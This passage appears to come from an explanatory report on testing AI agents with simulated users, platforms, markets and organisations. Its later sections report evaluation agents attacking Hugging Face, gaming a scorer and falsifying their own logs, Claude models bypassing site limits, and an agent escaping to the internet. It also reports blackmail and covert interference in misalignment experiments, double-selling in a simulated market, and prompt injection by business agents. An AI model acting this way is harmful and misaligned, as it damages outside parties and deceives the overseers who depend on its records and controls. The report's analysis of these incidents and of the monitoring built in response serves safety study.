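The simulated users made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones look too hard. On tasks where the agent succeeded in 60 per cent of simulated conversations, it succeeded with 39.0 per cent of the American participants. On tasks where it always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of them. Chance may explain part of the second difference, because the researchers classified each task using only five simulated conversations. An agent with a true success rate of 20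 per cent would fail all five about a third of the time.

### Better instructions

Because the simulated customers were too polite and too forthcoming, Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried new instructions for customers simulated by GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after mistakes.

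| Measure | People | Standard instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of customer's words in first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages proposing an alternative | 12% | 8% | 6% |
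| Average gap in agent's success rate | not applicable | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | not applicable | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer came closer to people on the first three measures, but it became too uncertain and showed less emotion, even though the instructions asked for frustration. The overall index fell and the agent's success rates became less realistic. This test used one set of instructions for one model, so it shows only that plausible changes can make a simulator worse. Other instructions may help, since Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated users to be less polite could reduce the gap for some of the groups they represented worst.

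*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had more success by automating the search for good instructions. A program wrote personas, tested them in conversations, and revised its method according to how closely those conversations resembled human ones. For customer service, the comparison was with the Carnegie Mellon conversations. People judged the resulting simulated users to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard simulated users. In a further test with live users, training an agent on conversations with these personas raised its task success by 23 per cent over the default methods. This improvement is stronger evidence than the resemblance, because the program was designed to increase resemblance.

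### Changing the model's weights

Another approach is to change a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that it writes more like a user. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared this with giving better instructions to simulated users of a conversational search system. By default, the simulated user wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for the human reference.

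The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish simulated messages from human ones and scored it by AUROC, where 0.5 means the classifier is guessing. They tried asking for short messages, revising the instructions automatically and providing human examples, but the score never fell below about 0.85. When they instead trained a small model on human messages, the score fell to 0.45.

Three people also tried to pick out the simulated user in 30 pairs of conversations. They identified the default version 28 to 30 times and the retrained one 4 to 11 times, while guessing would give about 15. Scores so far below 15 suggest that they noticed a difference but mistook the simulated user for the human, although Zerhoudi and colleagues take the result as a sign that people could not tell the two apart.

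The change in weights also made the test of the search system more accurate. On 116 difficult turns, retrieval quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.016 for the human queries, 0.15 for the default simulated user's and 0.03 for the retrained one's. A developer who required a score of 0.05 would have approved the system after testing it with the default user, although it scored below that threshold on human queries. An instruction to write short queries reduced the error but did not remove it. On an easier set of 41 turns, none of the simulated users had a detectable bias.

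The human messages came from the organisers of a search competition, not from the records of a live service. The researchers did not study user satisfaction or the decision to stop, leaving both for later work, though both matter a great deal in refund disputes.

Evidence from customer service is less complete. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small models on about 88,000 support chats from a telecommunications company. Volunteers could barely tell the best model's conversations from real ones, but a classifier could do so 97.7 per cent of the time. The model had played both the customer and the support worker, so the classifier may have relied partly on the worker's messages. When the model wrote only single customer messages within real conversations, the classifier's accuracy fell to 77.9 per cent. The study measured realism and did not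 test whether results with these simulated customers could predict an agent's success.

### Can the measures detect a bad simulator?

A developer who repairs a simulator needs a measure that would show if the repair had failed. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested several such measures in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by introducing ten faults. For example, they told simulated users to approve broken work, pursue a different goal or favour one AI agent over others.

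The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures detected five or six each. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but it had an advantage because they had also designed the faults. They also used tasks such as building websites and designing graphics, for which the Carnegie Mellon team had not developed its index.

Still, the result exposes a weakness in counting words and phrases. In one of their examples, which had no planted fault, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner. One produced the image files and the other only wrote instructions for making them elsewhere, but the user called both results "perfect". Both replies may sound human, but the developer can't tell from them which agent did the work.

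Simulators can also rank differently on different measures. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a model trained to play users scored slightly higher than much larger general-purpose models on one index of simulation ability. The same model came last of six overall in the comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, which used 351 real sessions.

### Comparing widely and confirming with people

As with the hospital simulations, inflated success rates matter less if the simulator still ranks the options, here AI agents, correctly. The Carnegie Mellon study could not test this because its human participants used only one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared nine agents using the reactions of real users in about 1,000 sessions per agent. Of their six simulators, the best at ranking agents had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human order, equivalent to ordering 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly.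 The simulator with the best overall score had a correlation of 0.44, equivalent to 26 pairs.

This level of accuracy is useful for narrowing a long list of agents but too low for choosing between two similar ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers compare many agents with simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. They also recommend that developers report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same, and test the simulator on human conversations that were not used to improve it.

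## Simulated users on a real platform, and tests that reached the outside world

The simulated customers in τ-bench changed orders in an imitation shop. Testers can also keep the real software and simulate only its users. In *WES* ("web-enabled simulation"), Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) describe WW, a system of this kind that they were building at Facebook.

WW runs simulated users on the code that serves Facebook's real users. When one simulated user sends another a friend request, the request goes through Facebook's actual back-end software, which runs on the company's servers. A conventional simulation of a social network uses a simplified model of the network. Facebook's software had hundreds of millions of lines of code, and engineers made over 100,000 changes to it every week, so a simplified model would omit a great deal and soon be out of date.

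WW predates today's chatbots. It tests the platform as a whole, including the AI classifiers that look for forbidden content.

### Bots, actions and observations

Each simulated user is a program, or bot, with a test account. The simplest bots choose at random from a list of permitted moves. Others follow written rules or use reinforcement learning, in which the bot tries different moves and receives a numerical reward for those that bring it closer to a goal.

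Ahlgren and colleagues divide a bot's moves into actions, which can change something on the platform, and observations, which cannot. Reading a message can be both, because the platform may mark the message as read. The engineers therefore split it into an action that fetches the message once and an observation that the bot can repeat. A bot limited to observations could work with real users' data, because it cannot affect what those users see. A bot that takes actions needs an invented social network or strict limits on which accounts it can reach.

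Every move the bots make goes through the mechanism, a layer of software between them and the platform. Engineers can use it to restrict the bots, for example by limiting how fast they act, or to give them a feature that Facebook has not released. To test a proposed privacy restriction, engineers can impose it on the bots and compare their behaviour with and without it. The platform's own code stays the same, which saves time because rebuilding the software can take hours.

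The mechanism also helps keep the bots away from real users, as do the platform's ordinary privacy controls. Isolation has to protect the platform too. Thousands of invented messages would distort the statistics Facebook uses to monitor its service, so the platform has to record bots' activity separately. The bots could also crash the service or use up its computing power. The paper aims to reduce this risk but does not claim to remove it.

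### A scammer and a target

To simulate a scam, WW needs at least two bots. The scammer bot learns by reinforcement, with a reward for finding suitable targets. The target bot follows written rules about how a likely victim behaves. Engineers, or a search program, then try different settings of the mechanism and measure how much each one hinders the scammer.

Facebook kept the settings secret, so this example is invented. Suppose a scammer bot finds 40 targets a day when it can search for any stranger, and 10 when the mechanism hides people with whom it has no friends in common. The second setting prevents most of the contacts. As Ahlgren and colleagues point out, hiding potential victims can work even if Facebook cannot tell which accounts belong to scammers.

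A setting that hid all users from each other would stop all scams but make the platform useless, so the search also aims to leave ordinary users almost unaffected. The engineers can also run many copies of the simulation at once and average the results, because any single run depends partly on chance.

Real scammers would adapt to a new restriction. The paper proposes an "arms race" in which the scammer bots keep learning ways around each improvement, but leaves this to future research.

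Engineers can use the same approach to test privacy. A bot tries to open another bot's private photos, which does no harm because the photos belong to a test account. If the bot can open them after a code change but never could before, the change may have broken a privacy rule.

### Real software with unrealistic users

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish *platform realism*, the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, from *end-user realism*, how faithfully the bots imitate people. WW's platform realism is high but incomplete, because its bots call the back-end software directly instead of using the screens and buttons that people see. WW would therefore not detect a "send" button that did nothing.

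How realistic simulated users need to be depends on what testers want to find out. The engineers found that they could detect some faults in the Messenger chat service with bots that only sent one another messages at regular intervals. If the number of messages fell after a code change, something had probably gone wrong. The scam simulation needs much more realism, because its scammers have to behave reasonably like real ones and its targets have to respond as ordinary people would. If real people are more trusting than the rule-based targets, the setting that works best in WW may not be the best one for Facebook.

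Bots can also be unrealistically capable. A bot that learns by trial and error may discover that it can act faster than any human. Speeding up the simulated clock to save time can also create timing faults that would not occur at normal speed.

Researchers without access to Facebook's code can build on open-source social networks such as Mastodon. In *SandboxSocial*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues connected AI agents to a real Mastodon server. Language models played the residents of a small town during an election, with personalities based on Reddit users' posts, while a local newspaper posted adapted versions of real headlines. The researchers surveyed the agents' opinions at each step. They warn against expecting the simulation to match the real world perfectly, and recommend it for exploring possibilities that deserve further study. A real server ensures that posts appear in the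 right feeds, but it doesn't affect whether language models change their minds about candidates as voters would.

### Bugs that involve more than one user

Conventional tests of a platform usually follow a single user and keep test users apart, because interactions between them make the results less repeatable. These tests can all pass even when the community as a whole shows a fault, such as a sudden fall in activity or a large change in what an AI classifier flags. Ahlgren and colleagues call such faults "social bugs".

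They analysed the most serious bugs in Facebook's live service and estimated that as many as 25 per cent were social. For at least 10 per cent of these social bugs, engineers had a suitable automated oracle, a rule that lets a program decide whether something has gone wrong. Together, these figures imply that WW could automatically check for about one in 40 of the most serious bugs. This is only a rough guide, because the paper does not report how many bugs the engineers examined or how they classified them.

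The test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test has passed, is harder to write for a community than for one user. A test of one user can check something simple, such as whether a message arrived. For a community, engineers have to decide how large a fall in messages should trigger an alarm, and adjust that threshold because WW has far fewer users than Facebook. WW also needed more computation than any other form of testing the company had, so engineers kept the less demanding tests and used WW for what those could not cover.

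### What Facebook published about the results

The 2020 paper describes a system that was still being built. It gives no total for the faults WW had found and does not compare WW's predictions with later events on Facebook.

The company's engineers continued to write and speak about WW, and *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) lists several of these later works. One is a 2021 paper on checking WW with metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody knows the correct result but engineers know how it should change. For example, they may not know how many messages a community of bots should send, but they can expect that blocking half the accounts will not increase the number. Another is an October 2021 talk about measurement problems encountered in WW's "deployment", so Facebook had put the system to some use by then.

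Another 2021 paper presented WW as a digital twin, a term engineers normally use for a software copy of a physical object. *EvoCLINICAL* (2023), which applies the idea to a cancer registry's software, explains how a twin of a software system differs. Engineers can in theory change software in any way, whereas a physical machine limits what they can alter. Information can also flow both ways, so the twin can help change the system it copies.

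*Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (2024) reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested Facebook, Messenger and Instagram with simulated users whose accounts had a richer starting state. These tests consistently covered more of the software and revealed more faults than tests with ordinary test accounts. They did not evaluate WW, and it remains unclear how many faults WW caught, how well its bots' behaviour matched that of real users, or whether Meta still uses it.

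### The closer the test, the greater the possible harm

A test on real systems can find faults that an imitation lacks, but mistakes can affect real people unless the testers isolate the test. WW's bots were fairly easy to contain because the mechanism gave them a fixed list of moves. Many AI agents can write and run their own programs, so they can try anything the computer and its connections allow, including moves the testers never considered. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the testers may also remove the model's usual safeguards to measure its full ability, which makes the agent more dangerous and isolation more important.

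Yet a completely isolated test can miss failures that appear in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. Its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured them. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new evaluations, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

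### The evaluation that led to an attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a known software weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

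The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

Faults in the benchmark contributed to the attack. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness that an agent had to exploit could not produce the required result. Agents given these tasks began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They also believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, although METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

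Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a serious problem for any test because investigators normally rely on such records to learn what an agent did.

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, although they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

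### What the agents achieved as a group

The agents reached milestones that METR judges they could not have reached alone. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the agents' main message board. Recipients often passed parts of their work to other agents. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment traceable to this coordinator. The agents also developed shared signals, such as "HOLD" and "VETO", to manage their work.

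Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. A benchmark that scores each agent separately would record only the failure, not what the other agents learned or how they used it.

The agents with impossible tasks had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because a general way of fooling the scorer would help them all. It is therefore hard to predict how often agents would cooperate like this in other settings. The agents that joined the message board were also a small share of those OpenAI had started. The incident shows that testing agents in isolation can miss a group's most dangerous abilities, but measuring those abilities would require deliberate experiments that vary the number of agents, their tasks and their channels of communication.

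### Claude on other people's websites

Three months later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a different set of incidents, which were much less severe but involved public bodies, and sorted them into four kinds. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access code, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

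Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the cases identified so far had had minimal real-world impact, and withheld the organisations' names partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved, and Anthropic notified the affected organisations.

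These cases are hard to interpret as evidence about Claude's behaviour. An agent that attacks a company because it believes the company is fictional might refuse if it knew the company was real. But an agent that has learned to expect simulations may also treat a real website as part of one. Telling a model that nothing in a test is real does not protect anyone if the testers are wrong to think the network is isolated.

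### Stronger isolation and faster shutdown

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and allowed them to resume case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. The company had begun to rebuild its test environments so that a breach of one part alone would not open a route to the internet, and it removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

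OpenAI also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. When the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

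These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent had reached the internet from an isolated training environment and kept running for two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central shutdown system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Output also halts if the shutdown system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice a problem and make the decision, so the total delay still depends on the monitoring.

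In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought together the company's safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release to outside users. Frontier training now takes place without internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they automatically stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement. OpenAI had already argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, the kind of structured argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it had yet to reach.

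Anthropic now uses a classifier to detect when a model is aggressively probing a test environment, trying to leave it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal evaluations. Where it had used its own isolation software, it found no cases of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to the compromise of an outside system.

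Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that in October the company went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That protects the owners of real websites, but testers then have to build working copies of the sites or have a language model imitate their replies. An agent can submit a false form to an imitation government office without wasting an official's time. However, the designers have to think of including that form, along with the restrictions and software flaws that an agent might meet on the real site.

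As a compromise, a test could separate actions from observations, as WW does, by letting an agent read real pages but submit forms only to an imitation. Testers would need to check the boundary carefully, because opening a page can sometimes change something on a website, just as opening a message could on Facebook. The agent might also notice when it moves from the real site to the imitation.

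## Simulated markets and organisations of AI agents

Tests of one AI agent at a time can miss effects that arise only when agents interact. A shopping agent that accepts the first offer meeting its customer's needs saves that customer time and may cost them little. But if every customer's agent does the same, sellers gain more from answering quickly than from cutting prices, and customers overall may pay more. OpenAI discovered a far more dangerous group effect by accident when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Testers can look for such effects deliberately in a simulated market or organisation. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) argues that simulation is necessary for studying systems whose overall behaviour emerges from interactions between different agents.

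### Microsoft's simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a market in which AI agents do both the buying and the selling. The team, mostly from Microsoft, published it in October 2025. A purchase has four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches a catalogue and receives the names and descriptions of some businesses.
2. It sends messages to the agents of the businesses that look suitable, for example to ask about prices or parking.
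3. The business agents reply, and can send an offer that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepts an offer by paying for it.

The customers, businesses and money are invented. One version of the market has Mexican restaurants and the other has home-improvement contractors. In the larger markets, 100 customers each want one to three items and one or two amenities, such as live music. A program generates 300 businesses by starting from what customers want, adding other items and setting prices at random. Only some of the businesses with the right menu also have the right amenities, so an agent usually has to ask about amenities.

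Bansal and colleagues calculate how much each customer gains from a purchase, which economists call utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer wanted, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items.

One of the invented customers, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her target price is $10.99. If that is also the average price, the meal is worth $21.98 to her. The three offers below are made up to show the calculation.

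| Offer | Price | Amenities | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | $12.50 | Both | $21.98 − $12.50 = $9.48 |
| Second | $9.00 | No live music | $0 − $9.00 = −$9.00 |
| Third | $10.00 | Both | $21.98 − $10.00 = $11.98 |

An agent that took the first offer would get Alice the evening she wanted but pay $2.50 more than necessary. An agent that chose on price alone would take the second, and under the formula the whole $9 would be wasted. This all-or-nothing rule is harsh, since a real customer might enjoy the flautas without the music. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of all the customers' utilities.

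### Good search and long lists

The researchers compared the agents with four simple ways of choosing a business:

- pick at random from those with the right menu
- pick the cheapest of those, ignoring amenities
- pick at random from those with the right menu and amenities
- pick the cheapest that meets every requirement, which gives the highest possible welfare.

They then gave the agents two kinds of search. With perfect search, each agent received the three best matches for its customer. With realistic search, it had to write its own query and look through results ten at a time.

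The commercial models beat the first two methods with realistic search. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 also beat the third and came very close to the highest possible welfare. The agents could therefore ask the right questions and choose well, but lost much of the benefit when they had to find the businesses themselves. Some smaller models had more basic problems. Qwen3-14B, for example, sometimes stopped before paying, or bought from several businesses without comparing them.

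Longer lists of search results reduced welfare. The approximate welfare figures below are for the restaurant market, where the highest possible figure was about 2,200. They come from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post about the study.

| Customer's agent | Welfare with up to 3 results | Welfare with up to 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
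| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Claude Sonnet 4 often chose businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred and still did worse than when it was given a short list. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability.

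Bansal and colleagues suggest that a habit of accepting early offers may explain part of the decline. An agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first. If so, long lists and hasty acceptance do more damage together than either would alone.

### The advantage of answering first

The researchers measured that habit by recording whether agents chose the first, second or third offer they received. Every model that completed purchases chose the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o always chose it in at least one of the markets. The paper concludes that speed gave businesses an advantage 10 to 30 times as great as quality did. The smallest advantage, however, was 4.5 times, for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

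The direction of this result is clear, but the ratios are very uncertain. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 purchases per model. If there were 15, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer 14 times (93.3 per cent) and the third once (6.7 per cent). Moving one purchase from the first offer to the third would cut the ratio from 14 to 6.5.

The comparison with quality is also weaker than it sounds, because the paper does not report that the offers in this test differed in quality. If they were equally good, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first one. The test shows that agents rarely wait for alternatives, but not that they would reject a better offer if they could see both.

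Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses may invest in faster replies instead of better products. Their simulation could not show this, because the business agents did not learn from lost sales. A test would need business agents that change their behaviour over many rounds.

### Manipulation by business agents

In another experiment, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some of these businesses used familiar marketing tricks, such as fake awards, invented reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the agent reading it. In the stronger version of the injection, businesses announced an emergency and claimed that the authorities had closed or were investigating competitors.

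| Customer's agent | Marketing tricks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often all payments to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after fake awards and reviews | Often all payments to the manipulator |

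Every model faced the same market rules, so these differences come from the models. A platform could still protect the weaker models, for example by checking awards before displaying them.

### The model or the market's rules

The preference for first offers is harder to assign to one cause. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) asked 28 models to choose from sets of hotels, showing all the options at once. Only five models, all small or weak, chose the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, whatever its qualities. In Microsoft's market, the best models also showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results. This suggests that much of the first-offer effect arises because offers arrive one at a time. A platform might reduce it by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together, although Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

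Showing the options together may not remove the bias completely. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shopping agents still strongly favoured the first option.

Other preferences depend on the model. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393. If most travellers used the same agent, hotels would have good reason to set prices to suit it.

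*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) provides more evidence that rules matter, in this case rules for pairing people with places, such as students with schools. Some of these rules ensure that nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, and they worked even better with AI agents than with people. The agents were also skilled enough to expose the weakness in rules that left room for strategy.

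### Newer models in a second-hand market

The models in Microsoft's market date from 2024 and 2025. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated market for used goods, where 100 agents each buy and sell. The goods and starting prices come from real eBay listings.

The researchers first ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, each with a single model playing every trader. They then made copies of each market. In each copy, one of five models ran the same 20 traders for another week, so every model started with the same goods, customers and history. They ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

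Under the ordinary instructions, agents had to sell only what they owned and describe it truthfully, but all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Each negotiation could look reasonable by itself, so testing one conversation at a time would miss the problem.

When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, these attempts rose from 71 to 107. Agreed deals also rose, from 1,457 to 1,921, so part of the increase in attempts probably reflects extra trading. The market's design contributed too, because the platform did not reserve an item once its seller had accepted an offer. Wang and colleagues chose this rule because people on real platforms often arrange sales through messages. Automatic reservation would prevent many double promises, whichever model was selling.

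The researchers also told the 20 traders to cheat. They measured the share of these traders' agreed sales that the platform recorded as complete even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated. This share rose from 14 to 55 per cent for GPT-5.4, but only from 13 to 16 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Across all five models, average weekly earnings per trader rose from $20 under ordinary instructions to $33 with cheating, mostly through sales of goods the sellers never had. The researchers then recalculated the earnings on the assumption that buyers who inspected such goods would refuse them. The averages fell to $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 with cheating, a difference of only 53 cents. Real buyers would not catch every fault, but the calculation shows how much inspection could reduce the gains from cheating.

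### A market with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard of the same model that the buyer already owned. The employees exchanged the goods in person.

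Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. In one comparison, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

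People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. A customer survey could therefore miss a disadvantage that is clear when the same goods are traded in parallel markets.

Project Deal does not validate Microsoft's results, because the goods, participants, models and rules all differed. Its software chose at random which agent acted next, so fast agents had no obvious advantage. Several agents bid against one another for some items, including a laboratory-grown ruby. The volunteers were also colleagues at an AI company, with little reason to cheat people they would meet at the exchange. Still, the project shows that agents can complete real trades that people are broadly satisfied with.

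### An office that restricts what each agent can see

Companies do not rely on every employee being honest or careful. They have one person prepare the accounts and another audit them. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, applies this idea to AI agents in a working system that writes documents. Three of its agents matter most:

- The *Composer* writes a draft from source documents.
- The *Corroborator* compares the draft with the sources and rejects it if any claim lacks support.
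- The *Critic* cannot see the sources. It scores how well the draft does its job, from 0 to 100.

A draft normally needs a score of 85 to pass. The Critic has no tool for opening the sources, so it cannot consult them even if another agent tells it to. Waites hides the sources because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may not notice when a draft fails to explain it.

Of 474 small writing projects, 69 per cent finished successfully. Across these projects, the Corroborator judged that 52 per cent of 733 documents contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with full records, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and last drafts.

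One project was impossible because it required a summary of research literature, but the only source was a list of search results with titles and short extracts. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. A later draft that only listed the papers scored 28. The Composer then refused to invent a summary and proposed four alternatives, and the Critic scored this response 85.

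The Composer's instructions already forbade fabrication, so they may explain this refusal as much as the division of roles does. Waites, however, describes the refusal as behaviour that nobody had instructed.

The study did not vary what each agent could see, so there is no evidence that hiding the sources from the Critic improved the results. The rise in scores is partly a product of the design, because drafts went back for revision until the Critic approved them. The nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents, which Waites takes as a sign of genuine checking, would also result if the Corroborator decided at random. All the agents used Claude 4.5 models, and the system drafted the paper under human direction.

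Waites acknowledges that the idea needs a controlled experiment. It could compare how a single agent, the present system, and a version in which the Critic can open the sources but is told not to perform on the same tasks. This would resemble Trist's comparison of two coal faces that used the same machinery.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" experiments of June 2025 also used a simulated organisation, but they tested whether a single agent would act against it. In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company learned that it would be replaced and that an engineer was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model's only real options in this set-up were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail.

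Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. These rates show that models from five companies were capable of the behaviour, but not how common it would be in real offices, where an agent might never find such a secret and could usually raise an objection or ask for help. According to Fortune, the researchers wrote that real deployments typically offer "much more nuanced alternatives".

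An unrealistic scenario can still be a useful test, because developers do not want a model to blackmail anyone even when it has no good options. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model towards extreme action, so that testers can compare invented prompts with those that businesses use.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in other invented workplaces. In one, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment that its colleagues had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and it did so once. Most of the others sometimes stopped or changed the work without permission but told the team.

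These figures do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers searched for a scenario that produced bad behaviour and refined it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might fail as often in a scenario designed around their weaknesses. Behaviour also varied between runs of the same scenario. In a test about a company founder hiding a payment from investors, GPT-5.5 helped hide the payment in one run, refused to send a misleading notice in another, and warned the investors in a third after the founder had told it to stop.

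Some models also suspected that they were in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in one. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues consider these numbers too small to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the other 8 runs without writing it down.

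## Simulated populations built from language models

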